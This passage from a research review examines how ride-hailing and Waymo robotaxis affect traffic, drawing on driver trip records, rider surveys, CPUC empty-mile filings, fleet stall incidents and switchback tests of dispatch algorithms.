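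Li and colleagues and Diao and colleagues both studied whole metropolitan areas, so averaging cannot explain why their results disagree. The years they studied explain more, because Li and colleagues' data stop in 2014, when Uber was new in most of their cities and few people used it. Its effect would have been small then, and other differences between cities could easily have produced an apparent one. Diao and colleagues had two more years of data, included a second company and used monthly data that covered more roads, so their result deserves more weight. In both studies, though, the effect on rush-hour travel time is small enough that a modest error in the comparison could change its sign.

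The number of rides explains much of the difference between ride-hailing's estimated effects in Austin and San Francisco. Tarduno estimated that Uber and Lyft made up about 1.5% of vehicle trips in the Austin area before they left, counting their empty driving as extra trips, compared with about 15% within San Francisco. Austin had a tenth of San Francisco's share but about a quarter of its effect. The two shares are defined differently, and the uncertainty in Austin's estimate is wide enough to account for the difference between a tenth and a quarter.

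The effect also depends on what riders would otherwise have done. Most people in Austin drive to work alone, as in many cities in the American South and West, so a ride there often replaces a car trip. In San Francisco or New York, a ride is more likely to replace a train, a bus or a walk, which adds more traffic. Tarduno therefore cautions against applying his figures to cities with extensive transit. All of these studies inferred the replaced trips from traffic speeds, transit counts and car ownership. These data do not show whether a rider gave up the bus or would otherwise have stayed at home.

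## Trip records and rider surveys

In the fall of 2016 Alejandro Henao, a doctoral student in civil engineering at the University of Colorado Denver, signed up to drive for Uber and Lyft to collect trip data he could not get from the companies. Over 14 weeks he gave 416 rides in a Honda Civic, tracked his mileage by GPS and invited passengers to fill in a survey during the ride. He got 311 responses. The key question was how passengers would have made the trip if Uber and Lyft had not been available.

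### A researcher behind the wheel in Denver

Henao, Marshall and Janson (2019), in *Impacts of Ridesourcing on VMT, Parking Demand, Transportation Equity, and Travel Behavior*, describe how Henao tried hard to limit the miles he drove without a passenger. After each drop-off he headed for the nearest parking space. He turned down pickups more than 15 miles away and kept both apps open to shorten the wait. Even so, 40.8% of his 4,951 miles were empty. He drove 636 miles while waiting for a request, 601 on the way to pickups and 784 to get home at the end of his shifts.

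Whether to count the drive home is debatable. Henao averaged only about six rides per shift, so the drive home adds almost two miles per ride, and a driver who worked longer hours would spread it over more passengers. Without it, his share of miles driven without a passenger falls to 30%. But he left out the drive from home at the start of each shift, which a full count would include.

Henao and colleagues assigned a mileage to each survey answer to estimate how much driving his passengers would otherwise have caused. Walking, cycling and staying home count as zero, as does transit unless the passenger would probably have driven to the station. Driving alone counts as the length of the ride plus a little for parking. A lift from a friend counts as twice the ride, because the friend has to drive back, and a taxi counts as 2.5 times the ride, because taxis carry passengers for only about 40%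 of their miles.

| Without Uber or Lyft, the rider would have | Riders | Miles driven without the service | Miles driven with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken transit | 69 | 27 | 769 |
| Driven alone | 59 | 670 | 936 |
| Stayed home | 38 | 0 | 370 |
| Walked or cycled | 37 | 0 | 196 |
| Taken a taxi | 30 | 640 | 568 |
| Done something else (carpool, lift, rental car, another app) | 78 | 635 | 779 |
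| All | 311 | 1,972 | 3,618 |

Total miles rose by 83.5%. Riders who would have taken transit, walked, cycled or stayed home made up 46% of the sample and accounted for 79% of the added miles. Passengers who would have driven themselves also increased miles, by 40%, because their own cars would not have had to travel to pick them up. Replacing a taxi reduced miles by 11%. Leaving out the drive home lowers the overall increase to roughly 55%.

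All of these percentages apply only to trips by people who used the service. CU Denver's *Ride-hailing increases vehicle miles traveled* (2018) correctly limits its result to those trips, but *The New Automobility* (Schaller, 2018) lists it as an 85% increase in vehicle miles "in the Denver area", which would mean that Uber and Lyft had nearly doubled the region's traffic.

The study covers one driver, one car and one region, and it is hard to know how closely his habits resemble those of other drivers. The same person recorded both the miles and the survey answers, which is a major advantage because the study did not have to combine mileage from one city with a survey from another.

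### What riders say they would have done

Erhardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 43% to 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced transit, walking or cycling, or would not otherwise have been made. Schaller collected several of these surveys, and three of them allowed only one answer per rider, so their percentages can be added.

| Survey | Car, taxi or lift | Transit | Walk or cycle | No trip | Last three together |
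|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large US metropolitan areas | 39% | 15% | 24% | 22% | 61% |
| Boston | 41% | 42% | 12% | 5% | 59% |
| Denver | 52% | 22% | 12% | 12% | 46% |

A later California survey, with travel diaries from 2018 and 2019, falls in the same range. According to Streetsblog's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options* (2024), researchers at the University of California, Davis found that 47% of trips replaced transit, carpooling, walking or cycling, and almost 6% were induced. Transit alone accounted for about 30%. The 47% is not quite comparable with the other figures because it includes carpooling.

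The totals agree more closely than the individual shares that make them up. The share of riders who would have stayed home is 22% in the seven-area survey and 2% in a New York City survey. New Yorkers have more ways of getting around, including the subway, but an elevenfold difference seems too large for that alone to explain. Part of it probably comes from how the researchers worded the question and whom they asked.

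A general weakness of asking riders what they would have done is that a wrong answer has no consequences for them and nobody checks it. A passenger who says "the bus" at one in the morning might have phoned a friend after learning that the next bus was 40 minutes away. In the Denver survey, the driver asked the questions himself and a sign in his car said he was doing research on transportation, so some passengers may have guessed which answers would interest him. The question also assumes that the destination would have been the same. Someone who rides five miles to a restaurant might otherwise have walked to one around the corner, and the form has no option for that.

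Changes in car ownership are harder to account for in surveys. Of Henao's respondents, 13% said they owned fewer cars because ride-hailing was available. Someone who has no car for this reason would truthfully answer "transit" when asked how they would have made a trip without ride-hailing, but might have driven if the city had never had Uber. In that case, the survey counts the ride as an extra car trip even though it replaced one in the long run.

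Austin provides a partial check on the hypothetical answers in surveys elsewhere, because riders there actually lost the service. Henao and colleagues cite a survey taken after Uber and Lyft pulled out in 2016, in which about four in ten respondents had shifted to a private car and only 3% to transit. Another 9% said they had bought a car. These reports of what people did suggest that ride-hailing replaced more driving than the hypothetical answers do. Like Tarduno's traffic estimates, though, they are weak evidence about cities with extensive transit.

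San Francisco allows a better check. The county's transportation agency estimated that 20% of ride-hailing miles were empty, or 25 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger. If riders would otherwise have covered 40 of those 100 miles by car, ride-hailing adds 85 miles of driving for every 125 its cars drive, or 0.68 per mile. Erhardt and colleagues got 0.69 from road speeds, without rider surveys. The close match is partly luck, because counting the empty driving of the taxis that riders gave up would lower the 0.68 to about 0.6, and counting the empty miles that the agency missed would raise it again. Still, the two methods give similar results despite having quite different flaws.

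### The mileage study that Uber and Lyft paid for

The companies eventually gave their mileage data to Fehr & Peers, a transportation consultancy they were paying. Balding and colleagues at the firm received figures for September 2018 in six regions, split into miles driven while waiting for a request, on the way to a pickup and with a passenger. They compared the totals with all driving in each region, which they estimated from federal and state highway data. Many drivers keep both apps open while they wait, so both companies log the same miles. The consultants therefore calculated a low estimate, assuming every driver always does this, and a high estimate, assuming no driver does.

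On average, 38% to 46% of the miles were driven without passengers, mostly while drivers waited for a request. In the San Francisco region the empty share was 37% to 44%, about twice the county agency's estimate of 20%, which left out some empty driving. The companies' figure also leaves out drivers' commutes with the app switched off.

Uber and Lyft accounted for 1% to 3% of regional driving, but their share was higher in the central counties, from about 2% around Seattle to 7% in Washington, nearly 8% in Boston and 13% in San Francisco. The memo was meant to help the companies "form appropriate narratives for both internal and external communication", and they emphasized the regional figures. Fehr & Peers (2019) announced that over 97% of miles came from personal and commercial vehicles. Uber said in Automotive Fleet's *Ride-Hailing* (2019) that its scale "is dwarfed by that of private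 cars and commercial vehicles". Its head of global policy for public transportation conceded that the companies were probably adding to congestion.

The 97% is correct but not very informative, since San Francisco County has only about 6% of its region's driving. The 13% is a gross figure, so it includes rides that replace taxi trips, even though these add no cars to the street.

Critics also overstated the evidence. Automotive Fleet reported that Uber and Lyft drivers spend most of their time driving without passengers. The consultants measured miles, not time, and by their midpoint estimates drivers carried passengers for more than half their miles in every region.

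### Where the figure of 2.6 miles comes from

In their 2023 article, Ratti and Rossant wrote that for every mile of personal driving Uber Pool removed, it added 2.6 miles by people who would otherwise have traveled some other way. Gizmodo repeated the sentence. The 2.6 figure comes from Schaller's 2018 report but has a different meaning there.

Schaller started with an average ride in New York, Chicago, San Francisco and Denver. The driver covers 5.2 miles with the passenger, 2.1 while waiting and 0.9 on the way to the pickup, for a total of 8.2. Based on the surveys, he assumed that of every ten riders, two would have driven themselves, two would have taken a taxi and six would have used transit, walked, cycled or stayed home. The two drivers would have covered 5.2 miles each, and the two taxis about 9.5 miles each, including miles without a passenger. Across all ten riders, this averages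 2.93 miles of driving replaced per ride, so the driver covers 2.8 miles for each mile replaced (8.2 divided by 2.93).

Pooling brings the 2.8 down to 2.6. Schaller assumed that 20% of riders share and each pair travels together for about half the way. A pair shares 2.7 miles and needs only one set of empty miles, so their two rides take 10.7 miles of driving, or a little over five each. Averaging four solo riders with one pooled rider gives about 7.6 miles per ride, and 7.6 divided by 2.93 is 2.6.

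Ride-hailing puts 2.6 miles of driving on the road for every mile it replaces, a net increase of 1.6 miles. Saying that the service "added" 2.6 miles therefore overstates the increase by one mile. Four out of five rides behind the figure are solo, so it doesn't describe Uber Pool. Schaller's phrase "personal driving" is also loose, because taxis account for almost two-thirds of the miles replaced.

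| Schaller's case | Ride-hailing miles per rider | Miles replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone would have driven, nobody pools | 8.20 | 5.20 | 1.6 |
| Typical riders, nobody pools | 8.20 | 2.93 | 2.8 |
| Typical riders, 20% pool | 7.62 | 2.93 | 2.6 |
| Typical riders, 50% pool (Lyft's goal) | 6.46 | 2.93 | 2.2 |
| Typical riders, 75% pool, far fewer empty miles | 4.14 | 2.93 | 1.4 |
| Suburbs, 90% would have driven, 10% pool | 10.61 | 6.30 | 1.7 |

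Pooling lowers the ratio of miles driven to miles replaced in every case, but never as low as 1. A pooled rider accounts for over five miles of driving, while the average rider would otherwise have caused under three. Pooling cannot make up this difference when six in ten riders would not otherwise have been in a car.

The calculation has the same weaknesses as the surveys it uses. It also assumes that pooled riders have the same alternatives as solo riders, which probably makes pooling look better than it is, since the Davis researchers found that people who use pooled services are more likely to be giving up transit. In contrast, Denver's own riders produce a ratio of 1.8, because more of them would have gone by car, so a single number for American cities hides differences between them.

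Schaller's *Can Sharing a Ride Make for Less Traffic?* (*Transport Policy*, 2021) revised the estimate city by city. With pooling counted, it gives increases in driving of 97% in Chicago, 114% in New York, 118% in both San Francisco and California's suburbs, and 157% in Boston, which are equivalent to ratios of about 2.0 to 2.6.

He also worked out what it would take for ride-hailing to add no traffic. Most riders would have to come from their own cars, and pooling would have to be common. Streetsblog (2021) lists two further conditions. Empty miles, which made up 35% to 49% of the total before the pandemic, would have to fall to 20% (California's robotaxis are at about 45%). Pooled riders would have to be alone for no more than 20% of their miles, down from 48%. Companies would have to meet all four conditions at once just to avoid adding traffic.

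### How many rides were really shared

*Case—Calyber*, a business-school teaching case, reports that pooled rides made up 20% to 30% of all rides at their peak. Figures like this can include riders who asked to share but were never matched.

Lyft said that 37% of its users in cities with a pooled option asked for one. In New York, the densest market in the country, 22% of Lyft's trips and 23% of Uber's were matched in February 2018 after heavy promotion, according to Schaller. Schaller Consulting's *New York City Rate of Pooled Trips* shows the rate climbing from the low teens in early 2017 to about 25% a year later, then leveling off. In Boston, the regional planning agency MAPC found that about one-fifth of customers chose a shared ride.

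Denver did much worse. Of Henao's 416 rides, 54 were pooled requests, and only eight of those were matched, which is under 2% of all rides. An unmatched pooled ride is worse for a city than an ordinary solo ride, because the car drives just as far and the lower price can draw people off the bus. In Santi and colleagues' simulation of Manhattan, nearly every trip was matched, but the simulation assumed that every passenger was willing to share.

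Uber and Lyft suspended pooled rides in March 2020 because the pandemic made sharing a car with strangers a health risk. Uber brought pooling back in 2022 as UberX Share, and Lyft dropped its version in 2023. In 2025 Uber started Route Share, which runs along set commuter routes with fixed pickup points, making it much closer to a small bus than to the door-to-door service in the simulations.

### Why riders refuse the discount, and where sharing works

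If a solo ride costs $15 and a pooled one costs $12 but takes about eight minutes longer, the rider saves about $22 per hour of delay. Many riders value their time above that. The offer is also worse than it looks because the delay might be two minutes or fifteen, and a rider with a train to catch has to plan for fifteen. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, described the difficulty as the question of "when exactly am I going to get there?" and the feeling that sharing a car is a little weird.

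MAPC found that nearly two-thirds of Boston trips cost more than $10 and that most carried a single passenger. This supports Cortright's objection to the MIT simulation, which is that such passengers are paying for privacy and certainty.

Discounts on pooled rides are least likely to attract the passengers whose sharing would take cars off the road. Schaller Consulting reports that drivers who switch to ride-hailing tend to choose solo rides for speed, reliability, comfort and privacy, while pooled rides draw mainly people who would have used transit. A deeper discount would fill more seats, but probably with people who would otherwise take the bus.

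Sharing trips can still be worthwhile. Bloomberg reported on researchers, including Jeremy Michalek of Carnegie Mellon University, who studied what ride-hailing costs society in crashes, congestion and pollution. They estimated that making every car electric, on a carbon-free grid, would cut those costs by just 16% to 17%, and that only sharing trips could offset them.

Shared rides are promising where many people are going to the same spot, because detours are short and arrival times are easier to predict. Transfers Magazine (2019) describes a flat price for shared Lyft rides around the University of California, Los Angeles, and a plan at Boston's Logan Airport to cut the fee on shared rides by $1.75. It gives no count of the cars saved by either incentive.

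The available ridership counts are modest. Schaller describes a service in Arlington, Texas, run by the shared-van company Via, that mostly linked a regional rail station with workplaces and a university campus and carried about 350 riders per weekday. When San Clemente, California, replaced two bus lines with subsidized Lyft rides, daily ridership fell from 650 to 70. AC Transit, across the bay from San Francisco, tried on-demand vans in place of some of its bus service. Two-thirds of the trips began or ended at a rail station, and an AC Transit manager concluded that the vans carried fewer people per hour than even a poorly used bus route.

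## Operating records of driverless taxi fleets

Ride-hailing drivers own their cars, choose their hours and can turn down rides, so a defender of the fleet simulations could blame them for part of ride-hailing's empty driving. That explanation does not apply to robotaxis. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its cars, pays for every mile they drive and directs them with one program. It began full-time commercial service in San Francisco in August 2023. According to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, it now has no competitor for paid robotaxi rides in California, so the splitting of rides among rival robotaxi fleets cannot explain its empty miles either.

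### What Waymo has to report

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses companies to carry passengers in self-driving cars and requires them to file reports every quarter. In an appendix to its proposed rules, the CPUC (2020) divided the driving into three periods:

- Period 1 covers the miles since the last trip when the car has no passenger and is not on its way to one.
- Period 2 runs from the point where the car accepts a trip to the pickup.
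- Period 3 runs from the pickup to the drop-off.

Periods 1 and 2 make up the empty miles. Companies report the miles for all three periods, both for each trip and as monthly totals. They also report how many passengers rode, when and in which census tract (a neighborhood of a few thousand people) each trip began and ended, and how many hours cars waited between trips.

The public sees much less than this. A company can claim that a figure is confidential and file a second copy with that cell marked "REDACTED". Waymo has made such claims about trips, incidents, complaints and charging. The CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page lists those claims as "currently under review" for every quarter of Waymo's commercial filings since spring 2022. *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (CPUC, 2024) postponed a ruling until the companies had also made claims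 about some newly required data. Waymo has left its monthly mileage totals public, so anyone can calculate how much of its driving was empty, but not on which streets or at what hour.

It is also slightly unclear which driving counts as period 1. The 2024 decision describes it as time when the car is available and waiting for a match. Driving to a charger fits the 2020 wording but arguably not this one, and these trips matter because Waymo's whole fleet is electric. Test driving belongs to none of the periods, so the company's cars drive more in total than these filings show. In 2022 Waymo corrected an earlier report that had included test driving.

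### How much of the driving is empty

Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, analyzed Waymo's monthly totals from August 2023 to December 2025. The company completed 13.8 million trips and drove 86.3 million miles, 53.6% of them with a rider. The share with a rider was 36% in the first month and leveled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025.

Trips averaged 1.4 passengers, which Abdelhalim interprets as a sign that riders are unlikely to share rides. But the average measures party size, not how many people would pool with strangers.

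Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the CPUC files, lists the monthly totals. The table sums these for selected quarters. Its last row uses figures from Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

| Quarter | Rides (millions) | Miles (millions) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 (with a rider) | Empty miles per ride | Miles with a rider per ride |
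|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2024 | 0.24 | 1.3 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Apr–Jun 2024 | 0.42 | 2.6 | 39% | 15% | 46% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 38% | 12% | 50% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 2.7 | 17.0 | 29% | 15% | 56% | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 4.2 | 28.1 | 26% | 15% | 59% | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 4.1 | 33.3 | 33% | 15% | 52% | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Abdelhalim reports that Waymo's empty miles per ride fell from about 5.1 in August 2023 to 2.8 at the end of 2025. Almost all of that fall came by December 2023, when the figure was 2.9. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, rides increased eighteenfold, but empty miles per ride did not change. The share of miles with a rider rose because rides got longer, which Abdelhalim attributes to expansion into suburbs and the start of freeway service. Denser service should shorten the drive to the next passenger, but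 Waymo was also expanding its territory, which may have offset the gain.

Matthew Raifman, who studies autonomous vehicle policy at the University of California, Berkeley, did a similar analysis covering January 2024 to September 2025. According to *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic*, he found that 44% of the miles were empty and that about two-thirds of the empty miles fell into a single category. The monthly totals for the same months show that 47% of the miles were empty, with 70% of the empty miles in period 1. He may have selected different files. In a later analysis that Hubbard cites, Raifman found that the share of miles with a rider had risen from 45% to around 58%.

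The improvement reversed in the third quarter of 2026, when 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were empty, up from 41.1% in the second. Rides fell by 3% while total mileage rose by 18%. Period 1 miles rose by 50%, and Hubbard's figures imply that the average drive to a pickup lengthened from about 1.0 miles to 1.2. Demand was weak in July and August, but September was Waymo's busiest month ever in the state.

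Charts of the industry's growth can hide empty driving. Our World in Data (2025) plots passenger miles from CPUC reports, a measure that counts a five-mile ride by three people as 15 miles and leaves out miles driven empty. Dividing Waymo's passenger miles by its total vehicle miles gives an average of 0.7 people aboard in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2 in Lisbon without the simulated fleet.

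### Why the cars drive empty

Abdelhalim told Smith for *Why, Robot* that robotaxis have to spread out from a depot before they can serve anyone. This probably adds some empty miles. Of the mileage that Uber and Lyft gave their consultants, 38% to 46% was empty. Waymo's share has been about the same, and slightly higher in its latest quarter. The comparison is a little unfair to Waymo, because Uber's and Lyft's figures leave out drivers' commutes with the app off, while Waymo's probably include at least some trips from the depot.

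Hubbard offers three possible reasons for the jump in the third quarter of 2026, but says the data are not enough to tell which is right. The most convincing is that the fleet grew faster than demand. This also seems to have happened in 2024, when Waymo was expanding into Los Angeles. Between March and May of that year, period 1 miles nearly tripled while rides rose by 71%, and the share of miles with a rider fell from 51% to 44%. That share did not pass 51% again until October. If the pattern repeats, some of the 2026 increase is temporary, although rides were growing quickly in 2024 and fell slightly this time.

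Waymo may also have been positioning cars for new territory. On August 14 the CPUC (2026) ruled on a filing about Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. Waymo's reporting area then grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18. Positioning would explain the extra miles only if the cars were available for rides at the time, because period 1 should not include test driving.

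The disruption to freeway service is the weakest candidate explanation. Waymo halted the service for more than two months and resumed it at the end of July. June fell entirely within the pause, and the empty share that month was 42%, barely above May's 41%. The pause by itself had little effect on the empty share, though cars could still have been badly placed while service was returning.

Waymo owns its cars and pays for their electricity and wear, so it has a reason to avoid empty miles. But it also has a reason to tolerate them, because idle cars near likely customers keep waits short, as in the Shenzhen simulation.

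### A projection for New York

In July 2026 the Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans used Waymo's California figures to estimate what robotaxis would do in New York, which had no robotaxi service to measure. Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, reports that the city's only trial, with eight Waymo cars, ended on March 31.

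According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo's cars drive 1.71 miles for each mile with a passenger, while New York's Uber and Lyft cars drive 1.49. Replacing Uber and Lyft cars with Waymo's would therefore mean 14.8% more driving for the same rides. Third-quarter data, released later, raise Waymo's figure to 1.92 and the gap to 29%.

Streetsblog NYC, which shares a parent organization with Open Plans, reported a projection that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day, or 147 per car, if no existing taxi trips disappeared. If they replaced Uber and Lyft rides instead, the same 14.8% gap implies an increase of about 38,000 miles a day.

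Both numbers assume that the cars could park as easily as they do in California, where the report estimates that they are parked for 58% of their waiting time. It finds that empty miles rise by 1.5% for each 1% decrease in parked time, which matches a simple calculation. A car that parks for 58% of its wait drives for the other 42%, so losing one percentage point of parking adds 1/42, or 2.4%, to its driving while waiting. This waiting time, called Period 1, accounts for about 64% of empty miles, and 64% of 2.4% is 1.5%. If New York's robotaxis could park for only 25% of their waiting time, the report projects that they would drive about 62,000 more miles a day.

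That calculation assumes the cars would wait as long between rides and drive as fast as in California. In Manhattan, where demand is dense, the next request might come sooner. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute, and it agrees with the Shenzhen simulation, in which parking idle cars removed most of the harm from an oversized fleet. Fagnant and Kockelman let their simulated robotaxis park anywhere for any length of time, which leaves out the harm idle cars do when they can't park.

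Waymo spokesman Ethan Teicher told Streetsblog NYC that the company's empty driving in California was "decreasing over time". This was accurate at the time, but the following quarter's figures contradicted it. He also rejected the idea that Waymo could replace New York's whole fleet. Waymo had about 3,500 cars nationwide, while the city had more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. The 2,000-car scenario does not require a complete replacement, but he is right that the total effect depends on the size of the fleet. Streetsblog NYC conceded that the increase in traffic would not be massive.

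On parking, Teicher agreed with the report, saying that waiting at the curb is important for reducing empty miles, and asked for "renewed focus on municipal curb management". However, robotaxis that park to avoid driving empty take up curb space that a city might want for buses, deliveries or residents. Open Plans recommends considering fees on robotaxis, limits on their travel in dense areas with good transit, and controls on how many cars a company can deploy.

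### When many cars stop at once

Human drivers usually get confused at intersections one at a time, but a single unusual event can stop many robotaxis together because they share software, a support team and charging sites. None of the fleet simulations from MIT included this possibility, because their cars always go where the program sends them.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing with the CPUC. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and they wait for an answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed the usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion.

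Requests for remote help form an ordinary queue. Suppose the remote team can answer ten requests a minute and normally gets five. If a blackout pushes requests to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five cars every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. The team has twice the capacity it needs on a normal day, but it cannot keep up because the blackout causes so many cars to need help at the same time.

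Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more when they could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that it cannot be sure the help was necessary in every case. It knows of two cars that emergency workers had to move.

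For comparison, Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops across California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day, though that total probably includes shorter stops. The rate was 4.9 per thousand miles in both the second and third quarters, so these stops rise with mileage rather than rides. Empty cars therefore take up the remote team's time as well as road space.

Waymo has since set up alerts for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need to send fewer requests. Both measures address the failure that had just occurred, but the next large failure was of a different kind.

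On July 4, 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo's robotaxis stalled in the gridlock afterward and that several ran out of battery. KQED reported that more than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that some people were stuck behind robotaxis for over three hours.

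These accounts do not separate the delay the robotaxis caused from the delay that a departing crowd of that size would have caused anyway. Stalled cars can be both a cause and a result of congestion, because they block lanes and strand more cars. Still, cars that run out of charge in a jam cannot drive away when it eases. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who generally supports the industry, responded that regulators and companies needed to "evolve as well".

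The CPUC's 2024 rules could eventually make such events easier to study. For each stop of two minutes or more that needs outside help, a company must report the location and whether the car blocked a travel lane, a transit vehicle, an intersection or emergency crews. Waymo released its December count voluntarily and said it was not giving up its confidentiality claims on the regular quarterly data.

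### The missing study of traffic speed

All of these records cover how far robotaxis drive and how often they stop, but none include traffic speeds. David Zipper, who writes about transport policy, told Streetsblog California (2026), "The presence of empty robotaxis does thicken traffic." That is almost certainly true, but the mileage records cannot show how much the empty cars slow everyone else down.

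A causal study would have to compare speeds on the same roads with and without robotaxis, as researchers did for Uber and Lyft in San Francisco and Austin. No such study of robotaxis seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, Riggs (2026) criticizes research on how self-driving cars affect vehicle miles for still relying on hypothetical scenarios when operating data exist, and proposes a minimum standard for the data that companies should release. His own evidence is also about mileage, showing that the share of Waymo's miles driven empty has fallen from about 63% to 44% since 2023. NACTO (2026), an association of city transportation officials, reports that city staff rarely have the data to judge how robotaxis affect congestion.

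The effect may also be too small to detect yet. In September 2026 Waymo gave about 51,000 rides a day across California, less than a third of the number that Uber and Lyft gave in San Francisco alone on a weekday in late 2016. Some of Waymo's rides replaced Uber or Lyft rides and added traffic only through the difference in empty miles, which has been close to zero for most of the period on record.

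Interruptions in service could provide a test like Austin's, but most have coincided with other events that disrupted traffic. Waymo suspended service in Los Angeles in June 2025 because of civil unrest and in San Francisco that December because of the blackout, and both events would have changed traffic even without robotaxis. The 2026 pause in freeway service would be a better test because roadside sensors already record freeway speeds every hour, but it could show only the effect on freeways, where robotaxis are probably a tiny share of traffic.

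A stronger design would repeat Erhardt and colleagues' San Francisco study using reported trips instead of trips reconstructed from car locations. Waymo already sends the CPUC the time and census tract of every pickup and drop-off. These records are less precise than car locations, but they cover every ride. Waymo keeps these and other trip details out of the public files.

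## Live trials of coordination algorithms

Waymo's records cover only one dispatch program, with no other program for comparison. Ride-hailing companies routinely make such comparisons. They write a new program for matching drivers with riders, test it in a simulator, and then use it for live requests part of the time. A few have published both results, so readers can see how much of the simulated gain appeared on the street.

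### Why an ordinary A/B test misleads

In an A/B test, a website shows a new button to a random half of its visitors and compares the two halves. This works because one visitor's button doesn't affect the other visitors. Riders in a city compete for the same cars, so a coordination algorithm tested on half of them can also affect the other half.

Suppose 100 people request rides when 80 drivers are free. A company tests a new program on half of the riders, and the program happens to claim cars slightly sooner than the old one. All 50 of its riders get a car, but only 30 of the other 50 do, so the new program completes 67% more rides in the test. If the company then uses it for everyone, the 80 drivers still serve 80 riders, because the program's whole gain came from taking cars away from the comparison group.

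The error can also hide a real gain. If a new program spreads drivers better across the city, riders in both the test and control groups find cars sooner, and the difference between the groups shrinks. *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* (2020) cites an auction experiment in which interference between bidders made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two.

Companies therefore use switchback tests, which alternate the whole market between the old program and the new one. *Ride-hailing Order Dispatching at DiDi via Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi does this. It divides the day into three-hour slices, alternates the programs between slices, and reverses the order the next day so that both programs run during rush hours.

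Switching leaves a smaller problem, called carryover. The new program takes time to change where drivers are, and that change takes time to fade. Suppose the program raises drivers' income by 2% once they are well placed, but the gain builds evenly over two hours and fades evenly over the two hours after the old program returns. If the programs alternate every three hours, the average gain is 1.33% while the new program runs and 0.67% while the old one runs. The measured difference is therefore 0.67%, a third of the true effect.

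Lyft had this problem when it tested a new matching program in 2021. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) reports that most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Measuring the settled effect required slices of more than four hours, so there were fewer comparisons per week and the test took longer. Lyft also discarded the data on either side of each switch.

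*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) notes that ride-hailing tests seldom last more than two weeks and typically find effects of 0.5% to 2%. Two weeks is long enough to learn whether drivers earn more, but too short for residents to sell a car or stop buying a transit pass. In Diao and colleagues' data, the loss of transit riders kept growing for four years. Even a perfectly run switchback test can therefore miss most mode substitution and many induced trips.

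### What a learned dispatcher does

DiDi's earlier program collected requests for a few seconds and then matched riders with drivers so as to keep pickups short. It took no account of where each ride would leave the driver. The newer programs at DiDi and Lyft add an estimate of that. Leaving out cancellations and a discount for later earnings, they score each possible match as

score = F + V(destination) − V(current place)

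F is the fare, and V is the money a driver can expect to earn over the following hours from a given place and time. Suppose a driver is somewhere with a V of $30. One rider offers $15 for a trip to a quiet suburb where V is $20, and another offers $12 for a trip downtown, where V is $40. The first match scores 15 + 20 − 30 = 5 and the second scores 12 + 40 − 30 = 22, so the cheaper ride ranks higher. The program picks the set of matches with the highest total score, which is the same kind of matching that Santi and colleagues used to pair taxi passengers.

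The programs learn V from experience, by reinforcement learning. In Azagirre and colleagues' example, one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns $300 and another earns $150, so V for that place and hour is their average, $225. Each new trip corrects the estimate. If a driver leaves Oakland on a $45 ride to a part of San Francisco worth $190, the total is $235, and the program raises Oakland's value by a small fraction of the extra $10. DiDi trained its first versions on a batch of past trips, such as a month's worth, and refreshed them every few days or weeks. Lyft's version updates continuously. In Miami, its values rose on New Year's Eve as drivers became scarce and fell back within the week.

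Qin and colleagues describe the drivers as a cooperative multi-agent system, but there are far too many possible joint choices for a program to learn. Their program instead learns the value of a location to a typical driver acting alone, and the matching step handles the coordination.

### Simulated and live gains at DiDi

DiDi's simulator replays a past day's requests and generates the drivers' movements. Qin and colleagues say they designed it to compare programs by capturing how requests, drivers and the dispatcher interact, not to copy the real market in detail. In simulation, the learned programs beat the old one by what they call a significant margin. In live switchback tests, a version that uses a neural network to estimate V raised three measures by 0.5% to 2%: drivers' income, the share of requests that got a driver, and the share of rides completed.

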